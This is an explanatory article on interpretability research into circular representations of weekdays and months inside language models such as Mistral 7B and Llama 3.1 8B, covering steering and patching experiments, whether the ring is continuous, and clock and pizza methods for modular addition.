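P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, takes a point in the plane and returns the smallest five-number vector that P maps to that point. The bracketed term is the step in the plane from the average activation to the new day. Applying the probe to x* gives exactly circle(a′), which confirms that the edit puts the activation at the intended point.

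The formula printed in the paper subtracts the average activation x̄ from circle(a′), but x̄ has 4,096 numbers and circle(a′) has two. The subtraction makes sense only after P and W have projected x̄ into the plane, as above. The correction is probably small, because the seven points on the circle average to zero, and a probe that fits well should therefore place the average activation near the centre.

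For example, suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the new day is Thursday. Thursday is number 3, so its point is (cos 154.3°, sin 154.3°) = (−0.901, 0.434). If later layers take the start day from the plane, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

The edit uses only the label "Thursday", not an activation copied from a prompt about Thursday. The formula does not use the original activation either, so the edited activation is the same whether the prompt originally contained "Monday" or "Friday". The edit also discards any information about the offset in the start item's activation, but this matters less because the model can still get the offset from the word "Two" in the prompt.

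Averaging out everything else also removes any second copy of "Monday" that could have competed with the new "Thursday".

### Two dimensions against the whole activation

Engels and colleagues made every possible change of start item in every prompt, which gives 49 × 6 = 294 edits for weekdays and 144 × 11 = 1,584 for months. (The text of the paper describes the alternatives as other offsets, but the formula changes the start item.) They measured each edit by the difference

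logit of the old answer − logit of the new answer

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A negative difference means the new answer now has a higher logit than the old one. The "old" and "new" answers are the correct answers before and after the change, even where the model would have got the question wrong. Mistral gets over a third of the weekday questions wrong, so even a perfect replacement of the start day would not always give the new answer the higher logit.

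For this reason the edit needs comparisons, and the researchers ran three.

| Edit at the start item | Information about the new day | What remains of the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | two dimensions | nothing |
| Five components | five dimensions | everything outside the five |
| Whole layer | the complete activation | nothing |
| Average | none | nothing |

The whole-layer edit copies in the complete activation from a prompt that names the new day, so its effect is roughly the largest that any change at that token and layer could have. Substituting the average removes the old day without adding a new one. The difference should then average close to zero over all the edits, because each pair of days occurs once in each direction and the two cancel.

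In early layers, the circle edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. This held for both models and both tasks, though Engels and colleagues consider the evidence strongest for weekdays. Two dimensions out of 4,096 are therefore enough for the later layers to identify the start day when the rest of the activation is an average that favours no particular day.

The circle edit also usually did better than the five-component edit, even though the circle's two dimensions lie within those five. This is possibly because the five-component edit leaves the other 4,091 dimensions unchanged, and they may still encode the old day. The edits differ both in how many dimensions they set to the new day and in what they do with the rest, so the comparison does not show that the other three components are useless. A fairer comparison would set the five components to the new day and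 average out everything else, as the circle edit does.

The experiments also don't show that the model *needs* the plane. Testing that would require erasing the ring while leaving the rest of the activation intact, and none of the four edits does this.

The error bars are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the 294 weekday edits were independent measurements. The edited activation doesn't depend on the original day, so in early layers, the six edits that change another day to Thursday with the same offset produce nearly the same run. The 294 values therefore come from only about 49 distinct runs. The agreement across two models and two tasks is more reassuring than the error bars.

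### Why late edits fail

The effect fades after about layers 15 to 17, roughly halfway through these 32-layer models. By then the model has copied the start item to the last token of the prompt, "is", where it will produce the answer. Later changes to the activation at "Monday" don't affect that copy.

The evidence for the copying comes from a separate set of patches on 40 pairs of prompts, half differing in the start item and half in the offset. Engels and colleagues transferred the output of one attention or MLP part at a time, at one token and one layer, between the prompts in a pair. They measured how much of the difference between the two answers each transfer restored. The parts that mattered were MLPs at the start item and the offset, a few attention heads that write to the last token, and then more MLPs at the last token.

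A ring can therefore be visible in a layer where it no longer influences the answer. The paper illustrates Mistral's weekday ring with activations at the start item in layer 30, well after the layers where the edits change the answer. Feucht and colleagues could also recover the ring at the start item throughout the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Later layers add to the residual stream without automatically erasing what is there, so the ring may remain after the model stops using it.

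Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a similar change with depth in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the month task, nearly the same weekday task and a third about clock hours. Their edit did not use a ring. To change January into February, they added the difference between the average activations for the two months:

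edited activation = original activation + average for February − average for January

This changed the models' preferences mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Similar edits to the offset also worked mainly in those layers, so the effect is less likely to depend on the start item and the answer both being months. The researchers also moved the last token's activation from one answer towards another, using averages grouped by the model's answer. These edits worked mainly in the final third of the layers.

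The switch came at a similar depth in all three tasks. It appears to be a general feature of how these models pass information from the question to the answer, and the ring edits fail in late layers for the same reason that other edits to the start item do.

### A plane found without calendar questions

The researchers fitted the circular probe to the same kind of prompts that they then edited, so it might have found a plane that works for these questions but has little to do with the weekday ring in ordinary text. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday edit in Mistral 7B with the plane their SAE search had found at layer 8 without using calendar questions. They still needed the prompts to fit a probe within this plane and locate each day, but they didn't use them to choose the plane.

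They also tried both layer 8 probes at neighbouring layers. Each layer adds to the model's residual stream, so a direction that really holds the weekday at layer 8 should probably hold it a layer or two earlier too.

| Source of the plane, both from layer 8 | Logit difference after editing layer 8 | After editing layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to calendar prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| SAE cluster from ordinary text | −2.01 | −2.32 |

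At layer 8, the plane fitted to the task gave a logit difference of −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. The SAE plane did a little worse, at −2.01, or about 7.5 times as probable. At layer 6, the SAE plane still made the new answer about ten times as probable as the old one, while the fitted plane gave a difference of 0.029, which leaves the two about equally probable. One would expect that result from an edit that erases the old day without writing in a new one.

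One possible reason is that a probe only has to read the weekday correctly, so its plane can include directions that happen to vary with the day in these 49 prompts at layer 8 but that later layers do not use, or that do not vary this way at layer 6. When the edit uses this plane to write a day, part of the change would go into those directions. The SAE plane comes from many different contexts, so it is less likely to include them. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a "more 'true' (or at least more robust)" feature.

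This strengthens the case that the ring found in Mistral on ordinary text is also the one it uses to answer, though the test covers only the weekday task and layers 6 to 10.

### Points off the ring

All the edits so far put the activation at one of the seven weekday points. They show that later layers respond to the plane, but a response at seven points could depend on the angle, on one coordinate more than the other, or on some less regular pattern. To find out, Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation at layer 5 to a grid of points covering the plane. They used 100 angles and distances from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, where 1 is the radius of the circle. The formula is the same as before, with circle(a′) replaced by

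(r cos θ, r sin θ)

where r is the distance from the centre and θ is the angle. For each point they recorded the weekday with the highest logit, and they repeated this for offsets of two, three, four and five days.

The angle determined the answer, which supports the claim that Mistral uses the two dimensions together. The map of answers would have had parallel stripes if Mistral had used only the first coordinate, and concentric bands if it had used only the distance from the centre. With only the first coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday would also have given the same result, because they share a first coordinate of 0.623.

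A result from Haim and McNamee may seem to contradict this. They changed the direction of the whole activation at the start item to that of another month, keeping its length the same, and this had little effect in their three models. That direction spans all the thousands of dimensions of the activation, whereas the angle in Mistral's grid is the phase within one plane. The result is still puzzling, because giving an activation the average direction for February should come close to replacing it with a February activation, and replacing the whole activation worked well for Engels and colleagues. Haim and McNamee had expected the failure because they found that angles between activations reflect the models' predictions only in later layers, but that doesn't explain why the two kinds of replacement should differ.

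The grid provides less evidence about how Mistral adds the offset. At Monday's angle, the correct answer is Wednesday when the offset is two days and Thursday when it is three, so each extra day of offset should turn the whole map of answers by a seventh of a circle. Any method that gives correct answers would turn the map in the same way, including ordinary addition, so the turn doesn't show that the model rotates the ring. Feucht and colleagues found the ring in Llama 3.1 8B at the start item, but not at the last token in layer 18, where that model combines the start item with the offset.

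Nor does the grid show that Mistral treats the angle as a continuous quantity. Suppose the later layers contain seven detectors, one per day, each of which measures how far the activation extends in its own day's direction. At distance r and angle θ, the detector for day a gives

r cos(θ − 2πa/7)

The largest of the seven values always belongs to the day with the nearest phase, at any distance from the centre. At 140°, for example, Thursday's detector gives 0.969r and Wednesday's gives 0.797r, so Thursday's value is still larger if the radius is halved or doubled. Seven separate detectors would therefore divide the plane into the same seven wedges as a model that measured the angle and rounded to the nearest day. Gupta and colleagues tested a similar grid at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and found seven spokes from the centre, one per weekday, along which small changes to the activation had the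 least effect. This also fits with the angle carrying the day, but it leaves open whether the positions between the spokes represent anything in the model.

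## Is the ring continuous, or seven separate points?

Steering can put an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday. That position could represent midnight, uncertainty about which day it is, or nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence suggests that it represents nothing and that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring. Most of the evidence for a continuous ring comes from a small test in Mistral 7B and from steering in one of Llama's last layers.

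Gupta and colleagues set two conditions for calling the ring continuous. Ordinary inputs should produce activations between the points for the days, and those activations should affect later layers as an intermediate value would. Most experiments test only one of these conditions.

### "Very early" and "very late"

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots cluster at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with gaps between neighbours. To test whether intermediate meanings would fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each of the seven days. They then plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the top two principal components of the plain day names.

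The "very early" version of each day lay towards the day before, and the "very late" version lay towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. The researchers took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously. Continuity would also lower the ring's mixture index.

This evidence is slim. It comes from a few short phrases in one model, at a layer well past the point where editing the start item changes the answer. The researchers published plots but no measurements of the shifts, and they didn't test phrases unrelated to time.

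### A curve through seven averages

Wurgaft and colleagues made a broader case in May 2026. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and read the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the model is about to answer. They reduced each activation to 64 principal components and averaged the results over all prompts with the same correct answer, so their ring represents answers. The ring that Engels and colleagues edited represents start items.

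They then drew a curve called a cubic spline through the seven averages. Between two neighbouring days, each coordinate follows a cubic polynomial,

a + bt + ct² + dt³

where t measures progress from one day to the next. The coefficients make each piece meet the following one with the same slope and curvature, and the last piece joins the first to close the loop. The curve passes exactly through the seven averages, but everything else on it is interpolation. It would look just as smooth if the model never used the positions between days.

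The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. They measured how far apart two outputs p and q are by the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = √(½ × the sum of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. If one output gives Monday 80% and Tuesday 20%, and the other gives the reverse, the distance is 0.447. Two completely certain answers that name different days are always at distance 1, so a model that was always certain would show no ring in its outputs. Llama's outputs form a ring because it gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer. In its plain-language account of the work, the interpretability company Goodfire still describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

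Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output distances less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. Distance along the activation curve is therefore a better predictor of how the outputs differ. But this is weak evidence of continuity, because distances along any two closed curves will be nearly proportional if both pass through the same days in the same order at roughly even spacing. Most of the points compared were also interpolated.

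### What the energy score measures

The steering experiment is more informative. For every ordered pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps and recorded the output at each step, averaged over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". In some of their tasks, unrelated words became more probable near the middle of the line than any single correct type of answer.

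They summarised the difference in an energy score. For an output p, let q be the nearest point on the curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. The energy at that step is

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

which is zero if p lies on the curve and grows as the two outputs overlap less. It is also equal to −log(1 − d²), where d is their Hellinger distance. Accumulated over the path, the energy for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

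A low energy shows that the outputs look normal, but not that they change gradually. A path that kept Monday's usual output until halfway, then switched abruptly to Tuesday's, would also have an energy close to zero. The evidence for gradual change is that the probability moves steadily. The comparison with the straight line isn't quite fair, because steering along the line replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation.

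The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a series of outputs along the output curve and searching for layer 28 activations that would produce them. The search started on the straight line between two days and could move in 32 dimensions. For weekdays, the search did not reward staying near the fitted ring, but the path still bent towards it. The path scored 0.77 on a measure where 1 means lying exactly on the ring, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. This is good evidence that, at layer 28, producing an output between two normal answers requires an activation near the arc between them.

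In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) steered a much smaller model, Pythia-410M, through a full week and a full year. After one circuit, the phase came back towards its starting point, but not exactly to it. Picozzi measured the phase in the model's outputs and spaced the days evenly by construction, so the even spacing isn't a finding. The steering went from one named day to the next, so it shows that the outputs can go round the week in order but doesn't test whether positions between days mean anything.

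### Steps from an early layer

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of spline in Llama 3.1 8B but steered much earlier, at the weekday token in layer 2. Their main prompts were ordinary sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided calendar questions at first because these push the model to name a day, which could make the response look discrete. The seven day names together had 74% of the next-word probability after the calendar questions and 2% after the ordinary sentences.

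To move a Monday sentence to another position on the ring, the researchers calculated

new activation = original activation + point on the ring − average for Monday

which preserves whatever else the activation holds about that sentence. As they moved round the ring at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. The activation at the end of the sentence followed the same pattern, which became more pronounced from layer to layer. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

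They then repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 still gave steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 gave a smooth change. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. But the two experiments differ in both layer and token, and the effects are hard to separate because the last token doesn't yet hold the answer at layer 2, and steering the weekday token no longer produces the intended answer by layer 22.

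A simple calculation shows how one ring can give both kinds of response. Suppose the final score for each day is

κ × cos(θ − the day's phase)

where θ is the phase of the steered activation and κ sets how strongly the model responds to differences in phase. Ignoring the other five days, the probability of Monday along the way to Tuesday is as follows (the values of κ are only examples).

| Distance from Monday towards Tuesday | Monday's probability, κ = 10 | Monday's probability, κ = 100 |
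|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 60% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 40% | 2% |

The answer changes gradually with the smaller κ, but with the larger one it stays at Monday almost to the midpoint and then flips. Gupta and colleagues similarly explain their result by saying that an edit near the output passes almost directly into the scores, whereas the many layers after an early edit can amplify some differences and suppress others.

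Neither result can prove whether the ring is continuous or seven separate points. A gradual change at layer 28 could occur even if the halfway point represents nothing, since a point midway between two separate states would give the same even split. Steps could also appear when the early activation is continuous, because later layers could round it to the nearest day.

### Seven regions of low sensitivity

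Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the positions between days are unnatural for the model. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary text often lie on plateaus, regions where a small change has little effect on later layers. Boundaries, where a small change has a large effect, separate the plateaus. If the days are separate states, each should have its own plateau.

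They measured this with a Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the layer 28 activation changes as each number in the layer 2 activation changes. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the overall sensitivity without favouring any direction. They estimated this norm at 56 positions round the ring and 17 distances from the centre. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from each day to form the seven spokes.

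The strength of the pattern depends heavily on the model and on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
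| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

We would expect large numbers in the first row from any model that has to choose between seven days, because the choice changes at the boundaries. The smaller numbers below are better evidence for plateaus. In Llama and Mistral, even a change unrelated to the ring has less effect when the activation is at a day. GPT-2 XL doesn't show this pattern, so its result is only weak evidence for separate states.

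The seven day names in the model's vocabulary seem to amplify the steps without causing all of them. Steering changes the scores for these names a great deal, even in sentences where they are very unlikely to come next. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a space before it), the effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens followed the same pattern. The words that followed it most closely weren't weekdays, and their output directions were no more similar to those of the day names than a random word's.

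The researchers caution that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that a model normally produces. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to the spline. The test would miss any real intermediate activations that lay off the interpolated curve.

### Does the ring hold the time of day?

The gaps between the points would most naturally represent time of day. If the phase followed the clock, each day would span about 51 degrees. With midday at the day's own point, midnight would be about 26 degrees to either side.

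Gupta and colleagues measured how far each of 22 clock hours moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation round the ring, using their sentences that named both an hour and a day. Early hours moved it towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported for Mistral. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, about a quarter of what a continuous clock would need, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size, so although the direction of the shift follows the time, a shift this small could come from almost any change to the sentence.

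They also tested whether the model uses the shift. Their prompts stopped just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and they calculated the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. If the ring held the time of day, moving "Wednesday" halfway towards Thursday should have pushed the prediction towards midnight.

| Change at the weekday token, all of equal size | Change in the predicted hour |
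|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction | less than 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, from late towards early | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, from early towards late | 1.1 hours later |

A change of 0.02 hours is just over a minute. The last two rows show that the prompts could detect an effect, and that the weekday token carries information about the time, which the model uses. That information isn't on the ring. This is the strongest evidence against a continuous ring in Llama, because it tests a specific intermediate meaning and includes a comparison that does show an effect.

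The time-of-day tests don't completely settle what "very late on Monday" does in Mistral, because the researchers ran them only on Llama. They also measured the effect on the predicted hour, not the predicted day. A small shift towards Tuesday could still make the model slightly more likely to say "Tuesday", though the plateaus suggest the shift would have little effect.

### Uncertainty moves the activation inwards

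A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean that the model is unsure which day is right. The gradual change that Wurgaft and colleagues saw in the model's outputs fits that idea. Gupta and colleagues tested it with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For each of the 21 pairs of days, they varied the wording from fully committed to one day, through an even split, to fully committed to the other. They used both orders of each pair and 32 sentence endings, for a total of 6,720 prompts, and read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

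Most activations stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days. As the wording became more balanced, they moved inwards along that spoke, ending 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the wording fully committed to one day. When the wording favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other sets of phrases, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

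Moving inwards along Monday's or Wednesday's spoke might work better than blending the two days, because on an ideal circle an even blend of Monday and Wednesday would look like a weak Tuesday.

The test is least clear for neighbouring days, whose spokes are so close together that their activations overlap. The researchers could cleanly separate only days two or three apart, but whether the ring is continuous depends on the arcs between neighbours. The data can't fully rule out some activations in the gap between Monday and Tuesday, for example.

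An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues also suggests that uncertainty has its own dimension, separate from the phase, which follows the day. They made the weekday questions harder for Llama 3.1 70B by using offsets of up to 20 days, which made the model less certain. They then averaged the layer 70 activations separately for four groups of offsets, from small to large. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings lined up into a curved, cylinder-like shape. Steering around the ring still went through the days in order for the first three groups, with the probability more spread out on each successive ring.

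### Weekdays in ordinary web pages

Time and uncertainty are only two guesses about what might fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues searched more broadly. They took 16-token excerpts ending in a weekday from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and plotted the other 32,799 in it, again using layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B.

At first the gaps between days seemed to be filled, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. But the text before a weekday could shift the activations for every day in the same direction, so a point could land in a gap without representing anything between two days.

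To check, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven versions with identical text before the day. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one, which removes any shift that all the days share. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven clusters with few points between them.

Subtracting the average wouldn't hide a continuous ring, because if "late at night on" moved every day forward, the seven points would rotate together and their average would stay near the centre. But the method can miss small rotations. A scatter of 0.23 radii would correspond to about 13 degrees if it all ran along the ring, so it could easily hide the few degrees that come from the time of day. Ordinary web text also seldom places an event near midnight, so even a model with a continuous ring might rarely use the gaps between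 the seven points in these excerpts.

### Weekends and winters

Engels and colleagues found an exception to the empty gaps. In Mistral, "weekend" tokens lie between Saturday and Sunday. Gupta and colleagues couldn't have seen anything similar in their web excerpts, because every excerpt they plotted as a weekday ended in the name of a day. They also tested Mistral only for sensitivity, so their work doesn't directly contradict the finding.

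The position of "weekend" is still compatible with seven separate states, because a weekend includes both Saturday and Sunday rather than being a moment between them. If the word partly activates the directions for both days, their sum will point midway between them, even if the model doesn't use a continuous phase. A word in one gap also wouldn't show that the rest of the ring is filled.

"Winter" and the other seasons in Mistral's month ring raise the same problem, but the month ring is more likely to be continuous than the weekday ring. The word statistics that seem to produce the month ring also place many other seasonal words in the year. In most of the models that Tiblias and colleagues tested, a circle was also the best fit for days of the year, most of which fall between the starts of two months. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, and acknowledge that a concept with seven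 fixed values may be especially likely to look discrete.

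## How could a circle be used to do modular addition?

Adding on a circle means turning through one angle and then another. The sum wraps around because a full turn of 360 degrees returns to the starting point. Researchers had reason to expect language models to use their circular representations of calendar terms this way, because small networks trained only on modular addition had already learned circles and calculated with them.

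### Circles learned from sums

In experiments on modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) plotted a network's embeddings of the numbers during training. The embeddings formed a ring at about the time the network began to correctly answer sums it had not seen.

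Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers. Their main example was a one-layer transformer with p = 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those first, and answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking. Its embeddings put each number on several circles at once, with

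phase of a on circle k = 360° × k × a / p

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns the phase makes as a goes from 0 to p. This network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

As with the modular-addition network that Prieto and colleagues trained, word statistics can't explain these circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proposes that they result from penalizing large weights during training. A network that sorts inputs into p classes often spreads the classes as far apart as possible, which takes p − 1 dimensions. According to the theory, this extra separation improves the training score by a bounded amount, however large p is, while using a circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount proportional to p. With enough classes, even a small penalty therefore favours the circle. The theory compares the full spread with a single circle.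 Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, but these still need only ten dimensions instead of 112.

### The clock method

Nanda and colleagues found that their network does modular addition by adding angles, a method that later papers call the clock. For days of the week, let θ be the angle of the start day and φ the angle of the offset, on a circle where seven days make one full turn.

If Monday is 0, Friday and the offset in "four days after Friday" are both 4, so each has a phase of 4 × 51.43° = 205.7°. The phases add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the phase for Tuesday.

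A network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it needs the addition formulas:

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

Friday and the offset are both at (−0.901, −0.434), so

- cosine of the sum: (−0.901)² − (−0.434)² = 0.623
- sine of the sum: 2 × (−0.434) × (−0.901) = 0.782

The result, (0.623, 0.782), is Tuesday's point on the circle. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate day c a score:

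score(c) = cos(θ + φ) cos(phase of c) + sin(θ + φ) sin(phase of c) = cos(θ + φ − phase of c)

Tuesday scores 1 and its neighbours 0.623.

The scoring step is easy for a network because each candidate's cosine and sine are constants that can be stored in the output weights. The addition formulas are harder because they multiply one input by the other, and most parts of a network only add up their inputs with fixed weights. Attention can multiply because it scales the content of one token by a weight that depends on the tokens. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four attention heads computed approximate products of this kind, each at a single frequency, and the MLP did the rest of the multiplication.

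Strong evidence supports this method. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The researchers also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, corresponding to the cosine and sine of the summed angle for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the network's error, while removing them made it perform worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

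### Why one circle is not enough

When 113 numbers are spaced once around a circle, neighboring numbers are about as easy to confuse as on a circle of period 100, because the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. A higher frequency separates neighbors but brings other numbers close together. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are almost at the same place, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn of 113 steps.

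Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this, because the right answer scores highest at every frequency, while the wrong answers that score nearly as high differ from one frequency to another. The table shows the cosine scores for the right answer and three wrong ones, calculated from the formula with equal weights.

| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
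|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The only distinct frequencies for a seven-day week are one, two and three turns a week. If a network added the scores for all three, the right day would get 3 and every wrong day exactly −0.5, a margin of 3.5. With one turn a week alone, the margin over the closest wrong days would be 0.377.

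### The pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network does if its attention can't multiply. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that it always weighted both numbers equally. Those networks also learned circles and solved the task.

With fixed attention, a network can only average the two points. The midpoint is

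cos((θ − φ)/2) × (cos((θ + φ)/2), sin((θ + φ)/2))

so it lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. Here are four questions whose answer is Tuesday:

| Question | Phases of the two inputs | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days after Friday | 205.7°, 205.7° | 205.7° | 1 |
| Three days after Saturday | 257.1°, 154.3° | 205.7° | 0.623 |
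| One day after Monday | 0°, 51.4° | 25.7° | 0.901 |
| Two days after Sunday | 308.6°, 102.9° | 25.7° | 0.223 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, since 25.7° and 205.7° are opposite directions. Each answer has its own line, and the region nearest each line forms a pair of opposite slices, which gives the method its name. Liu and colleagues had plotted similar slices in 2022 for a small network with p = 11.

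The network still has to turn half the angle into the whole angle, and to treat the two opposite slices as the same. Absolute values do both, and an MLP can compute them easily, because two ReLU neurons give |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The useful approximation is

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

At t = 25.7° or 205.7°, the left side is 0.467 and the right side is 0.623. The matching formula for the sine, which shifts t by 45°, gives 0.614 instead of 0.782. Both values are too small by a similar proportion, so they give an angle of 52.7°, close to Tuesday's 51.4°. Zhong and colleagues found a more elaborate version of this approximation in their trained networks.

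The final score is nearly the same as the clock's, with one extra factor:

score(c) = |cos((θ − φ)/2)| × cos(θ + φ − phase of c)

When the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, the factor is zero and their midpoint is at the centre, whatever the answer. On a twelve-month circle with January as 1, "two months after August" and "three months after September" would both have their midpoint there, although the answers are October and December. A network can compensate by using other frequencies, at which the same pair isn't opposite.

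### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues' two tests follow from these formulas. In the pizza method, the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, so the first test divides how much that score varies among sums with the same difference by how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.17 in their example with fixed attention and 0.85 in their example with ordinary attention. The second test changes each input's embedding slightly and compares the effects on the output. The effects should be the same in the pizza method, because averaging treats both inputs alike, whereas in the clock method the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

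A third experiment kept only one circle of the embeddings. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to 33%, and it failed when the inputs differed by particular amounts, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula also accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Not every network learned a circle, however. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% met a strict standard for circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. If deeper networks often solve pure modular addition without a clean circle, a language model with 32 layers might do so too.

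### One method or two?

Later work has made the two methods look more alike. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a trained network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks followed that pattern.

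*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pure clock does not arise in practice. Zhong and colleagues had published two networks, one as an example of each method, and the 2025 paper examined both. The clock should give a thin circle at the input to the MLP, because the angles have already been added. Instead, at any one frequency, both networks had nearly the same filled disc, which is what averaging produces. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds had overlapping results on both of the 2023 tests. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without mixing them first, formed a torus, with one circle for each of the two numbers being added.

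Statistical tests can tell the two kinds of network apart, and a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention do respond to the summed angle straight away. Nanda and colleagues' main result still holds, because they found the summed angle in the MLP's output, which is compatible with a disc at its input.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network can get a reliable answer by summing imperfect neurons. In the paper's two-layer networks with p = 23, each neuron has one frequency and its own phase. Its output contains the correct cosine score plus unwanted terms that depend on its phase. The phases are spread evenly, so most of the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds the neurons' outputs. In an idealised version, this leaves a peak at a + b and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. The false peaks arise because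 the pizza method depends on the difference between the inputs. The frequency a neuron ends up with depends on its random starting weights, because the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned grows fastest.

A network can also use a circle to multiply, by converting multiplication to addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer learned multiplication modulo 113 this way. For example, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3² and 6 equal to 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents on a circle to get 3⁵, which is 5.

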